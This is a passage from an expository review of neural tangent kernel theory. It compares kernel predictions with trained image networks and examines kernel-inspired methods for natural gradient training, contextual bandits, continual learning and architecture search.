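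The kernel K, which describes networks before training, did as well as the NTK or slightly better. Lee and colleagues found the same on other image datasets and recommend trying K first. If the NTK captured what training adds to a network, one would expect it to clearly outperform K.

The infinite-width limit can also remove the effect of an architectural feature. Convolutional networks share weights across positions, which lets them detect the same shape anywhere in an image, but without pooling this sharing has no effect on the output in the limit. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting and cropping the test images. The wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

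### Ordinary training breaks the match

Most practitioners don't train networks under the base conditions. For example, they use larger learning rates. A linearised network diverges above a critical learning rate, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of its kernel. A real network can still train somewhat above that rate by moving to a region where the loss is less sharply curved, which changes its kernel. Larger rates improved the fully connected and pooled networks by one or two points, and the convolutional network without pooling by five in the standard parameterisation.

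Weight decay also breaks the correspondence. It pulls the weights toward zero, whereas regularised kernel regression penalises their distance from their initial values. For the convolutional network without pooling, in the NTK parameterisation, weight decay and early stopping together raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, above the kernel's 66.8%.

When Lee and colleagues combined these practices with data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped and shifted copies of the training images, the networks won with all three architectures:

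| Architecture | Best augmented network | Best augmented kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 85.6% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 86.7% | 84.8% |

Part of this margin arises because the compute needed for kernel regression grows with the cube of the number of training images, so Lee and colleagues could not add all the altered images to the training set. Instead, they averaged 32 or 50 kernel predictors, each fitted to one altered version of the data.

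The kernel result of 84.8% was a large improvement on the 77.4% that Arora and colleagues had reported in 2019. Another group had reached 89.8% by 2020, but their kernel did not correspond to any finite network, and they had tuned it on the test set. An 18-layer residual network (ResNet) reached 94.9% in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019), a set of experiments on common assumptions in deep learning theory.

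Goldblum and colleagues also sampled the tangent kernels of several architectures. The theory seemed to apply to some fully connected and basic convolutional networks, but its predictions failed for practical architectures, and ResNets showed the opposite of the predicted trend. The team traced this reversal to combining skip connections, the links that make a network residual, with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their statistics over a batch of examples.

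They also tested the idea that training has no bad local minima, which is true of the squared loss in the kernel regime. They proved that fully connected ReLU networks inherit the local minima of linear classifiers. When they started a network near one of these minima on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed at 1.57, whereas it fell to 0.006 from an ordinary initialisation. So real networks do have bad minima, and a sensible starting point avoids them. The initial weights matter, as they do in kernel theory, but this doesn't imply that the network stays close to them during training.

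### Image networks forced to be linear

Comparing a network with its own linearisation removes the difference between finite and infinite width at initialisation. Chizat and colleagues did this by multiplying the output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, by factors from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the factor grew, then levelled off. They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet sevenfold, and trained both with the largest factor. Training did not change which inputs activated each neuron, which indicates that the networks had become effectively linear in their weights.

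In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) directly trained the linearisations of two older networks: LeNet, a small digit recogniser, and AlexNet, which they trained to distinguish ten kinds of snake. The last two rows of the table are from Chizat and colleagues, and the rest are from Samarin and colleagues.

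| Network | Data | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% |
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
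| ResNet, 7 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Widening LeNet brought it closer to its linearisation, as the theory predicts. On MNIST the gap between the two almost disappeared, but on the harder CIFAR-10 it was still 13 points at 60 times the usual width. The small change for AlexNet means little, because the test set had only 500 images.

These gaps overstate how much fixed features hurt performance, because the linearised networks didn't fit their training data. The linearised VGG-11 reached 61.0% training accuracy and the linearised ResNet 55.0%. The ordinary LeNet fell short partly because it has only about 60,000 weights, while fitting ten outputs on each of 50,000 images requires solving 500,000 equations. The wider networks have enough weights, but many of the equations are nearly redundant, which makes gradient descent extremely slow.

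Lee and colleagues had the same trouble with their pooled network. After more than 10 million steps, its linearisation was still below 90% training accuracy and reached about 70% on the test set. Solving the kernel regression directly for the same architecture gave 77.0%. Comparing a network with exact kernel regression therefore gives better evidence about the features than comparing it with a linearised network trained by gradient descent. The slow training still matters to anyone who wants to train a linearised network that way.

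Fixed features can also perform much better than the ones these networks start with. Chizat and colleagues quote accuracies of 82.3% and 84.2% on CIFAR-10 for two methods that learn no features, more than 20 percentage points above their linearised networks.

### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical NTK of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To compare the kernel matrices A and B from two moments in training, they used

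distance = 1 − ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The distance is zero when one matrix is a multiple of the other, so a change of overall size doesn't count. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then kept changing at a slower, steady speed. The slowdown also occurred when the learning rate stayed constant.

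To measure how useful these changes were, they trained the full network for some number of epochs, linearised it, and then trained only the linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of linearising at the start. When they linearised after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, the linear model did about as well as a fully trained network. A fixed kernel can therefore describe the later part of training if it comes from a partly trained network.

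Large learning rates only partly explain the early mismatch. When Fort and colleagues repeated the second stage with the full network at a very low learning rate, the network still beat the linear model if the switch came within the first few epochs. With later switches, the two performed about equally.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute the idea that the kernel improves quickly and then enters a slower phase. They extracted the kernel of a small convolutional network at many points in training, fitted each kernel to all the training data, and measured its test error. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved like its linearisation. The kernel's test error then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time, until the network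 had nearly fitted its training data at 32 epochs.

On a logarithmic time axis, the distance from epoch 1 to 2 is the same as from epoch 16 to 32, so steady progress on such a plot looks like a fast start and a slow finish on a linear one. Vyas and colleagues say their results are compatible with the earlier measurements. In both studies, the initial kernel was a poor guide to training after the first few epochs.

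### The gap grows with the dataset

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because a different method may do better with more data. Vyas and colleagues measured how fast the error falls as the number of training examples m grows. They trained the same small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They used the NTK parameterisation and the same optimiser settings for the network and its kernels, so they all have the same infinite-width limit.

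In each case the error fell roughly as m^(−β). To halve the error, one needs 2^(1/β) times as many examples:

| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network kept its advantage over the infinite-width kernel, whose exponent was 0.213, at different widths and learning rates. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024. A learning rate three times higher gave 0.333, and one ten times lower gave 0.262.

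A wide enough network must behave like its kernel, so making it wider should eventually hurt its performance. With 4,000 training images, Vyas and colleagues found that as the network grew wider, its error first fell, then rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a second task, deciding whether a photographed house number was odd or even, with 1,000 training images and up to 4,096 channels. However, Lee and colleagues found that wider networks did better in most of their settings, and that an intermediate width was best only for convolutional networks without pooling in the NTK parameterisation.

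Using a kernel from a partly trained network does not fully repair the theory. Vyas and colleagues confirmed that a kernel extracted after training on m images, then fitted to the same images, is about as accurate as the network. But when they froze the kernel after 16,000 or 64,000 images and gave it more data, its exponent was only about 0.1. The frozen kernel started with better features, but the network's features kept improving as the dataset grew. Theories that let the NTK change while holding its higher-order counterparts fixed couldn't match the network either. Small finite-width corrections to the kernel limit may therefore be accurate for very wide networks and still miss most of what happens in ordinary ones.

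### Why fixed features cost data

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d = 100 dimensions, and the correct answer depends on only one unknown direction u, so that y = g(u·x). Kernel regression, ignoring the untrained network's output, predicts

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)

This is a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training example. The correct answers affect the weights cⱼ, but the functions Θ(x, xⱼ) depend only on the kernel and the training inputs. The prediction therefore lies in an m-dimensional space of functions that does not depend on u.

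Let g be a cubic polynomial, chosen so that y has no constant, linear or quadratic part on the sphere. As u varies over all directions, the possible targets span a space of dimension

d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 − d = 171,600

If every direction u is equally likely, an m-dimensional space can capture on average at most a fraction m/171,600 of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 5.8%. Capturing half the variance on average takes at least 85,800 examples with any fixed kernel. For a polynomial of degree k, the dimension grows roughly as d^k/k!, so doubling d multiplies the dimension by about eight in the cubic case.

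A network that learns features can turn its neurons toward u. It has to find only 100 numbers, after which the problem is one-dimensional. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved that nonlinear networks can learn such targets from fewer examples than kernels need. How many fewer depends on the target and the training method. For a pure cubic, the gradient at a random starting point contains little information about u, so gradient descent may need far more than 100 examples.

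Aitchison (2019) points out in *Why bigger is not always better* that infinite Bayesian networks have the same limitation: their kernel is fixed, so they can't learn representations. But a fixed kernel is a serious handicap only when the data contain structure that a network can discover. If the answer depends on all the input directions in no particular pattern, learning features may help little.

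### What the kernel limit gets right

Sufficiently wide networks are known to match kernel regression. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a version of the theorem for networks with one hidden layer. In this version, with high probability, the match holds at every input and throughout training, so the network and kernel regression also make nearly the same error on new data.

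A recent experiment seems to contradict the equivalence between wide networks and the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 10,000 neurons per layer on simulated data with 15 inputs, using about 670 training examples in each of 50 trials. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the networks' error by 7.35%, from 0.207 to 0.192. For three versions of the NTK, the same change reduced the error by 0.1%, left it almost unchanged, or increased it by 3.4%. The best kernels had an error of about 0.063, a third of the networks'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold well in practice.

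Their experiment is weaker evidence than the image comparisons. They trained the one-layer networks for 3,000 epochs and the two-layer ones for 6,000, so the extra layer may not explain the improvement. The theorem they tested describes the end of training, but the networks may not have finished learning the patterns with small eigenvalues. They also generated the data from one of the kernels, which gave kernel regression an advantage.

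At ordinary widths, the kernel limit is most accurate on easy tasks or early in training. It can also predict which changes to an architecture will help. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, pooling raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points for both convolutional networks and their kernels.

In 2026, Simon and colleagues still described linearised networks as useful simplified models, though ones that overestimate how much data real networks need. The theory accurately predicts a linearised network's average test error from its kernel and the data. It also helps explain why networks tend to learn simple functions first, and it reproduces double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear, but a fine-tuned network starts with features from earlier training instead of random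 ones.

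## Did kernel theory improve optimisation, exploration and continual learning?

Kernel theory can describe a network poorly and still lead to a useful algorithm. Wenger and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tested this for three practical problems: training a network quickly, deciding how much it should explore when choosing between options, and teaching it new tasks without making it worse at old ones. For each problem, other researchers had proved a guarantee for sufficiently wide networks. Wenger and colleagues examined networks of ordinary width and some much wider ones.

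Most of the tests used the NTK parameterisation, which favours the theory. None used muP, and they leave open whether the theory could more accurately describe wider networks or networks with other parameterisations.

### Training with natural gradient descent

In the kernel regime, gradient descent is slow when the kernel's eigenvalues differ widely. With the eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues computed for MNIST digits, a learning rate just large enough to correct the first pattern of error in one step would shrink the third by only 1.7% per step, so halving that third pattern would take about 40 steps.

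Natural gradient descent removes this difference. Write J for the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xⱼ) at the training examples, so that the empirical kernel Θ(X, X) is JJᵀ. For a squared loss and a network with more weights than training examples, each step changes the weights by

−η Jᵀ (JJᵀ)⁻¹ (f(X) − y)

where η is the step size. If the network is nearly linear over the step, multiplying this by J gives the change in its outputs. JJᵀ cancels its inverse, and the outputs change by −η(f(X) − y). Every error therefore shrinks by the same fraction η, whatever its eigenvalue. With η = 1, a linear model would fit all its training data in a single step.

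Natural gradient descent is older than kernel theory. Shun-ichi Amari developed it in the 1990s, and K-FAC, a cheaper approximation for large networks, dates from 2015. Kernel theory supplied a reason to expect fast convergence on neural networks. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that two conditions are enough:

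- **Kernel condition:** the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix JJᵀ, here called λ₀, is greater than zero.
- **Stability condition:** J changes by at most (C/3)√λ₀, for some C below 1/2, as long as the weights stay within a distance of 3‖y − f₀(X)‖/√λ₀ from where they started.

The number C measures how far the network is from being linear, and it is zero for a linear model. The theorem holds for step sizes η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², and the squared error falls by at least a fraction η at every step. The largest step size is 1 for C = 0 and 0.32 for C = 0.25, and it falls to zero as C approaches 1/2.

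For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that both conditions hold with high probability if the width is at least of order m⁴/λ⁴, where m is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. Comparable theorems for ordinary gradient descent require step sizes of order 1/m, so the natural gradient's advantage should grow with the size of the dataset.

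Wenger and colleagues measured both conditions. They estimated C by moving the weights in random directions to the edge of the permitted region and calculating how much J changed. The stability condition has to hold throughout the region, so a single value above 1/2 violates it.

| Network | Data | Kernel condition | Stability condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 16 synthetic points | smallest eigenvalue rises sharply near 500 neurons | fails at every width up to 10 million neurons |
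| Fully connected, 3 or 5 layers | the same 16 points | smallest eigenvalue rises sharply near 500 neurons | C falls near 500 neurons but stays well above 1/2 |
| WideResNet, 10 layers | 400 CIFAR-10 images | holds even at small widths | C exceeds 1/2 by many orders of magnitude |

A WideResNet is a residual network with extra channels in each layer. It became less stable as Wenger and colleagues added more images, so the results from 400 images probably understate the problem for the full dataset of 50,000.

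The failure at 10 million neurons doesn't contradict the theorem. With 16 examples and a λ of 0.01, for instance, m⁴/λ⁴ is already about 6.5 trillion. The synthetic data were also difficult for their size, because the inputs were random points in a square, rescaled to length one, which places all 16 on a quarter of a circle, about 5 degrees apart on average. Nearly identical inputs make the smallest eigenvalue tiny, so J must be stable over a larger region and may change less. Extra width helps only slowly. In the proof by Zhang and colleagues, the bound on the change in J shrinks as n^(−1/6), where n is the width, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many neurons.

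A more serious objection is that Wenger and colleagues call the two conditions necessary, but Zhang and colleagues proved only that they are sufficient. A network could violate the stability condition and still train quickly, because the condition covers every direction from the initial weights, out to three times the farthest the linearised network's weights could need to move, whereas training follows a single path. Zhang and colleagues examined one such path for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained to tell handwritten fours from nines. With 6,000 neurons per layer, a natural gradient step moved the outputs almost straight toward their targets.

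Wenger and colleagues measured the conditions, not the speed of training, so their result removes the guarantee for practical networks without showing that the optimiser is slow. Zhang and colleagues mention that K-FAC and similar approximations had already succeeded on a variety of tasks, but this is weak evidence for the kernel explanation if the networks involved don't satisfy its assumptions.

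*Convergence Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) later relaxed the stability condition for networks that learn to satisfy differential equations. Its proof requires J to be stable with respect to each neuron's weights separately, rather than all the weights at once. But the width it requires still goes to infinity as the step size approaches 1, so the proof doesn't cover the fastest training at any finite width.

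### Choosing actions under uncertainty

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm receives a list of numbers describing each of several options, picks one, and observes the reward for that option only. For example, a news site that chooses which article to show a reader finds out whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Regret is the total reward the algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. The algorithm needs to try options that don't currently look best, because one of them may be better, but too much experimenting wastes rounds on bad options.

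The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule scores each option by adding its predicted reward to γ times the uncertainty of that prediction, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose option A has a predicted reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while option B has a predicted reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With γ = 0.1, the scores are 0.605 and 0.52, so the rule picks A. With γ = 1, they are 0.65 and 0.7, so it picks B. With γ = 1,000, they are 50.6 and 200.5, so it still picks B, but the predicted rewards barely affect the scores.

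Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, used a neural network to predict the rewards and kernel theory to obtain the uncertainty. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, scores an option x in round t as

f(x) + γₜ √(g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x) / n)

Here g(x) is the gradient ∇f(x) at the current weights and n is the width. The matrix Z is a constant c times the identity, plus the sum of g gᵀ/n over all the options chosen so far. The square root is large when g(x) points in a direction that earlier choices have not covered. For a fixed kernel, the square root is the regularised version of the error bar from kernel regression, written in terms of weights instead of training examples.

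Zhou and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently wide network, the regret over T rounds grows at most as d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is roughly the number of patterns with non-negligible eigenvalues. If d stays constant, the bound on average regret per round is about a tenth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100. The proof assumes only that the rewards are bounded and the noise is well behaved, but the bound is worse for reward functions that the kernel fits poorly.

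This guarantee requires a particular γₜ, which has to be large enough to cover the error from treating a finite network as linear. The fastest-growing part of the formula is proportional to

n^(−1/6) √(log n) L^(9/2) t^(19/6)

where L is the depth. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies this term by about nine. Offsetting that with width takes 2¹⁹, or about 500,000, times as many neurons, even ignoring the logarithm. For a width of 100 and a depth of three, with c and all the unspecified constants set to one, the term reaches about 300 million by round 100. The expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the algorithm almost only explores.

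The theorem also requires a width of order T⁷L²¹. For 10,000 rounds (T) and a depth of two (L), this is about 2 × 10³⁴ neurons, ignoring logarithms and constants. Zhou and colleagues used 20 neurons in their 10,000-round experiments, and they say the bound is probably far from tight. They also replaced γₜ with a constant, choosing the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

Wenger and colleagues tested the theoretical γₜ on six classification datasets with two to 26 classes, where the algorithm earns a reward by picking the right class. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 or 1,024 neurons. The theoretical γₜ did worse than every alternative except random choice, and often did no better than random choice. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 neurons made no visible difference, because it reduces the formula's fastest-growing term by only 17%.

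These tests used the default parameterisation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, rather than the NTK parameterisation. Wenger and colleagues repeated the experiment on one dataset with the NTK parameterisation and saw the same overexploration.

A constant γ of 0.01 gave the lowest regret, but nobody would know that value in advance, and searching for it means making the mistakes that a bandit algorithm should avoid. Wenger and colleagues therefore also set the scale by marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data when averaged over its prior distribution of weights. This probability is low if the prior lets the weights vary far too little or far too much, so maximising it fits the scale of the error bars to the data. The resulting regret was close to that of the best constant.

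The successful method still approximates the network by a linear model around its trained weights, and calculates the uncertainty from the empirical NTK at those weights. The experiment is therefore evidence against the formula for γₜ, but much weaker evidence against error bars built from a network's gradients.

In their original experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared NeuralUCB with a version that used the same kind of network but explored by occasionally choosing at random. NeuralUCB had lower regret across three synthetic reward functions and four real datasets, which suggests that its uncertainty estimates helped it find useful options. It also beat a variant that kept the features fixed at initialisation, as kernel theory assumes. The best algorithm therefore took the form of its uncertainty estimates from kernel theory, but it let its features change and did not use the scale the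 theory gives for those estimates.

The error bars take a lot of computation because Z has a row and a column for every weight. On MNIST, the network of width 100 has 784,100 weights, so Z has about 600 billion entries. Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal on the real datasets. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) instead applies the UCB rule to the last hidden layer and lets the rest of the network learn the features. Earlier methods of this kind had worked well in practice but had no regret guarantee. With 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, the matrix has only 10,000 entries. But according to *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023), inverting either kind of matrix is often intractable for complex networks in real applications.

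### Protecting old tasks with orthogonal gradients

Continual learning means training one network on a sequence of tasks without returning to earlier data. The usual measure of forgetting is the drop from a task's peak accuracy to its accuracy after the final task, averaged over all tasks except the last. For example, if accuracy on a task peaks at 90% and is 60% after the final task, forgetting on that task is 30 percentage points.

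An update perpendicular to ∇f(x) leaves the output on an old input x unchanged, at least for small steps. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, turned this into an algorithm. After each task, it stores the gradients ∇f(x) for some of the training examples and converts them into a set of mutually perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂, and so on. When the network learns a new task, the algorithm replaces each loss gradient g with

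g − Σᵢ [(g · vᵢ)/(vᵢ · vᵢ)] vᵢ

This subtracts the part of the update that would alter the stored examples' outputs. A small enough step in the remaining direction doesn't increase the new task's loss. A network usually has far more weights than stored gradients, so many directions remain.

The weakness is that the stored gradients go out of date as the weights move. Citing theory on overparameterised networks, Farajtabar and colleagues assumed that a network with many weights can find a good solution for both tasks close to the old one, where the gradients are still about the same. They also found that large learning rates made the algorithm worse, as one would expect if the weights then leave the region where the stored gradients are accurate.

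In the kernel regime, the gradients do not change during training. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that in this regime orthogonal gradient descent exactly preserves the network's output on every training example from earlier tasks, after any number of tasks, if it stores the gradients for all of those examples. They also report that in networks that were not overparameterised, changes in the kernel made the algorithm less robust to forgetting.

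Farajtabar and colleagues tested orthogonal gradient descent on networks with two hidden layers of only 100 neurons. They made five tasks by shuffling the pixels of MNIST digits in five fixed ways and stored 200 gradients. The table gives test accuracy after training on all five tasks.

| Method | First task | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important weights | 64.5% | 80.6% |
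| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 88.4% |
| A-GEM, which stores 200 old examples | 85.5% | 89.4% |
| Training with access to all earlier data | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The algorithm prevented much of the forgetting in networks far too narrow for the kernel theorems. Some forgetting remained, because final accuracy was 79.5% on the first task and 92.4% on the last, though the tasks were equally difficult. The gradients changed during training, and the algorithm stored only some of them. Both can cause forgetting, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A-GEM, which adjusts updates so that they don't raise the loss on its stored examples, did slightly better and doesn't need the gradients to stay fixed.

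A-GEM also needs less memory here. The network has about 89,000 weights, so storing 200 gradients takes about 18 million numbers, compared with 157,000 for 200 images. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) still describes orthogonal gradient descent as an appealing baseline, but one that needs a lot of memory and computation. Other researchers continue to extend the method, and *ONG* (2025) combines it with natural gradient descent.

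### Do wider networks forget less?

If kernel theory applied to ordinary networks, widening them might be enough to reduce forgetting, because each weight would move less. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that wider networks did forget less. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits rotated by five different angles, and WideResNets on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained on each task for five epochs.

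| Network | Width | Accuracy just after learning a task | Accuracy at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32 | 95.5% | 65.9% | 36.9 points |
| Fully connected | 2,048 | 96.6% | 75.2% | 26.7 points |
| WideResNet | standard | 81.1% | 47.1% | 37.3 points |
| WideResNet | 8 times wider | 87.5% | 59.7% | 29.4 points |

Extra depth did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured several changes that could explain the benefit of width. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular and had more entries near zero. The weights also stayed closer to the solution for the first task, which they connected to lazy training. They did not recommend width as a practical remedy, because it uses computing power inefficiently.

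Wenger and colleagues suspected that five epochs were too few. They trained WideResNets of increasing width on split versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) for either five or 50 epochs per task. With five epochs, wider networks did forget less, but mainly because they had learned less, reaching a lower peak accuracy on each task. With 50 epochs, the networks learned each task well and forgetting no longer fell with width. The weights also moved far from their initial values, even in networks wider than people normally use.

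A fully connected network trained on rotated MNIST did behave as kernel theory predicts. As Wenger and colleagues widened it far beyond practical sizes, the relative movement of its weights approached zero and its forgetting steadily fell.

Undertraining explains the short runs by Wenger and colleagues better than it explains the original result. In the experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, wider networks were more accurate just after learning each task and still forgot less. The difference between the two studies' results may come from the learning rate. Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network, whereas Wenger and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for every WideResNet.

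An earlier experiment gave a similar result to the longer runs. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained three kinds of convolutional network on one set of CIFAR-10 classes and then another, for 30 epochs each, which was enough to fit the training data perfectly. Wider networks performed better on each task, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width.

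Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that width reduces forgetting only when it also reduces feature learning, which would explain both sets of results. They measured the relative drop in accuracy rather than the drop in percentage points, to allow a fair comparison between networks that had learned each task to different degrees. On split CIFAR-10, widening a residual network reduced forgetting in the NTK parameterisation, but not in muP, where the features keep changing at any width.

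On this account, a briefly trained network stays lazy enough for width to help, but longer training takes it out of the lazy regime. Graldi and colleagues repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment and found that longer training, with reasonably large learning rates, changed the kernel more. The effect of depth also fits this account, because a deeper network's kernel changes more during training in both parameterisations.

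The training equation also gives the speed of forgetting. For a squared loss, if eᵢ is the error on an old example and eⱼ the error on a new one, the loss on the old task changes at the rate

−Σᵢⱼ eᵢ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) eⱼ

This holds for any amount of feature learning, but outside the lazy regime Θ changes along with the features, so predicting forgetting requires following the network throughout training. Graldi and colleagues derived equations that do this for an infinitely wide muP network with one hidden layer. The equations take a lot of computation to solve, so they used only 30 MNIST images, but the forgetting in finite networks approached the predicted amount as width increased.

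A lazy network learns each new task less well because it can't change its features. Graldi and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning from near zero (the lazy regime) to 1 (muP). Stronger feature learning always lowered the error when the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, but when it learned the classes in sequence, average accuracy was highest at a strength of about 0.1. Above that, forgetting rose sharply and extra width brought no benefit. The best strength was the same for narrow and wide networks, so one could find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

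The best strength also depends on the tasks, and moved closer to 1 when they were more alike. In experiments on TinyImageNet with many classes per task, the network learned reusable features from the first task, and later tasks hardly changed them. Wider networks then forgot less even with strong feature learning. Graldi and colleagues compare this to pretraining, and cite earlier work in which larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained.

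## Can the kernel at initialisation pick or prune an architecture before training?

A designer has to choose a network's architecture before training it, but the only sure way to compare two architectures is to train both. Neural architecture search automates the choice. The designer lists the permitted building blocks, and a program tries combinations of them and keeps the best network it finds. In the benchmark NAS-Bench-201, each network repeats a small cell with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a plain copy of its input, or nothing. The benchmark includes the trained accuracy for all 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, so researchers can look up how good a search method's choice was.

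Without such a table, searching takes a lot of compute. *KNAS* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that one early search occupied 800 GPUs for 28 days. Later methods let all the candidates share one set of weights, which often cut the search to a day or less on one GPU, but a network's accuracy with shared weights is a poor guide to its accuracy when trained alone. Kernel theory suggested a faster method, which replaces each training run with a score computed from the untrained network's NTK. If the NTK stays fixed during training, the kernel at initialisation already determines how training will go.

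### Three scores from one matrix

The three best-known scores all start from the empirical NTK matrix Θ(X, X) of a freshly initialised network on a batch of training images.

Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, score architectures partly by the kernel's condition number κ, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Gradient descent in the kernel regime is slow when the eigenvalues differ widely, so a low κ should indicate a network that is easy to train. With a learning rate that corrects the fastest-shrinking pattern of error in one step, halving the slowest takes about 70 steps if κ is 100 and about 7,000 if κ is 10,000. Their method, TE-NAS, combines κ with a count that doesn't come from the kernel, of the regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space, with a different linear function on each.

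KNAS scores an architecture by the mean of all the entries in the kernel matrix, and a higher mean is supposed to be better. Xu and colleagues argue that the smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of training and can't exceed the overall size of the matrix. This is true, but a large matrix can still have a small smallest eigenvalue.

In *NASI*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2021) use the kernel's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. They proved that for very wide networks, an upper bound on the training loss falls as the average eigenvalue rises. They also limit the trace to keep training stable at the intended learning rate. But the bound stops improving after the first step of training, so it gives little information about where training ends.

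The scores can disagree even on a tiny example. Take two training images and two possible kernels:

| Kernel matrix | Condition number | Mean | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 everywhere | infinite | 1 | 2 |

With the second kernel, every update changes both outputs by the same amount, so the network can't learn to tell the images apart. Selecting by condition number correctly rules out this kernel, but selecting by mean favours it over the first, and the two have the same trace.

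### The reported savings

Chen and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well κ ranks the networks in NAS-Bench-201 by test accuracy. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that κ and accuracy put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They found a τ of −0.42, which means that the network with the lower κ is more accurate in about 71% of pairs.

TE-NAS searched a larger space, called DARTS, for four hours on one GPU and found a network with a 24.5% error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two older searches had taken 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days to reach 26.0% and 24.3%. But the best fast rival in the same table, a weight-sharing method called P-DARTS, reached 24.4% after about seven GPU-hours of searching on CIFAR-10. TE-NAS took roughly half as long as P-DARTS.

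NASI was faster still, taking 0.24 GPU-hours to search the DARTS space against 1.2 for TE-NAS, and its network had a slightly lower error on CIFAR-10 (2.79% against 2.83%). Shu and colleagues repeated the search with random labels, and with random noise in place of the images. The errors of the chosen networks hardly changed (2.95% with the real data, 2.90% with random labels and 2.97% with noise). They present this as evidence that NASI's choices will transfer to other datasets. It also means the score contains almost no information about the task, so it can find networks that are good in general but not the one that suits a particular dataset.

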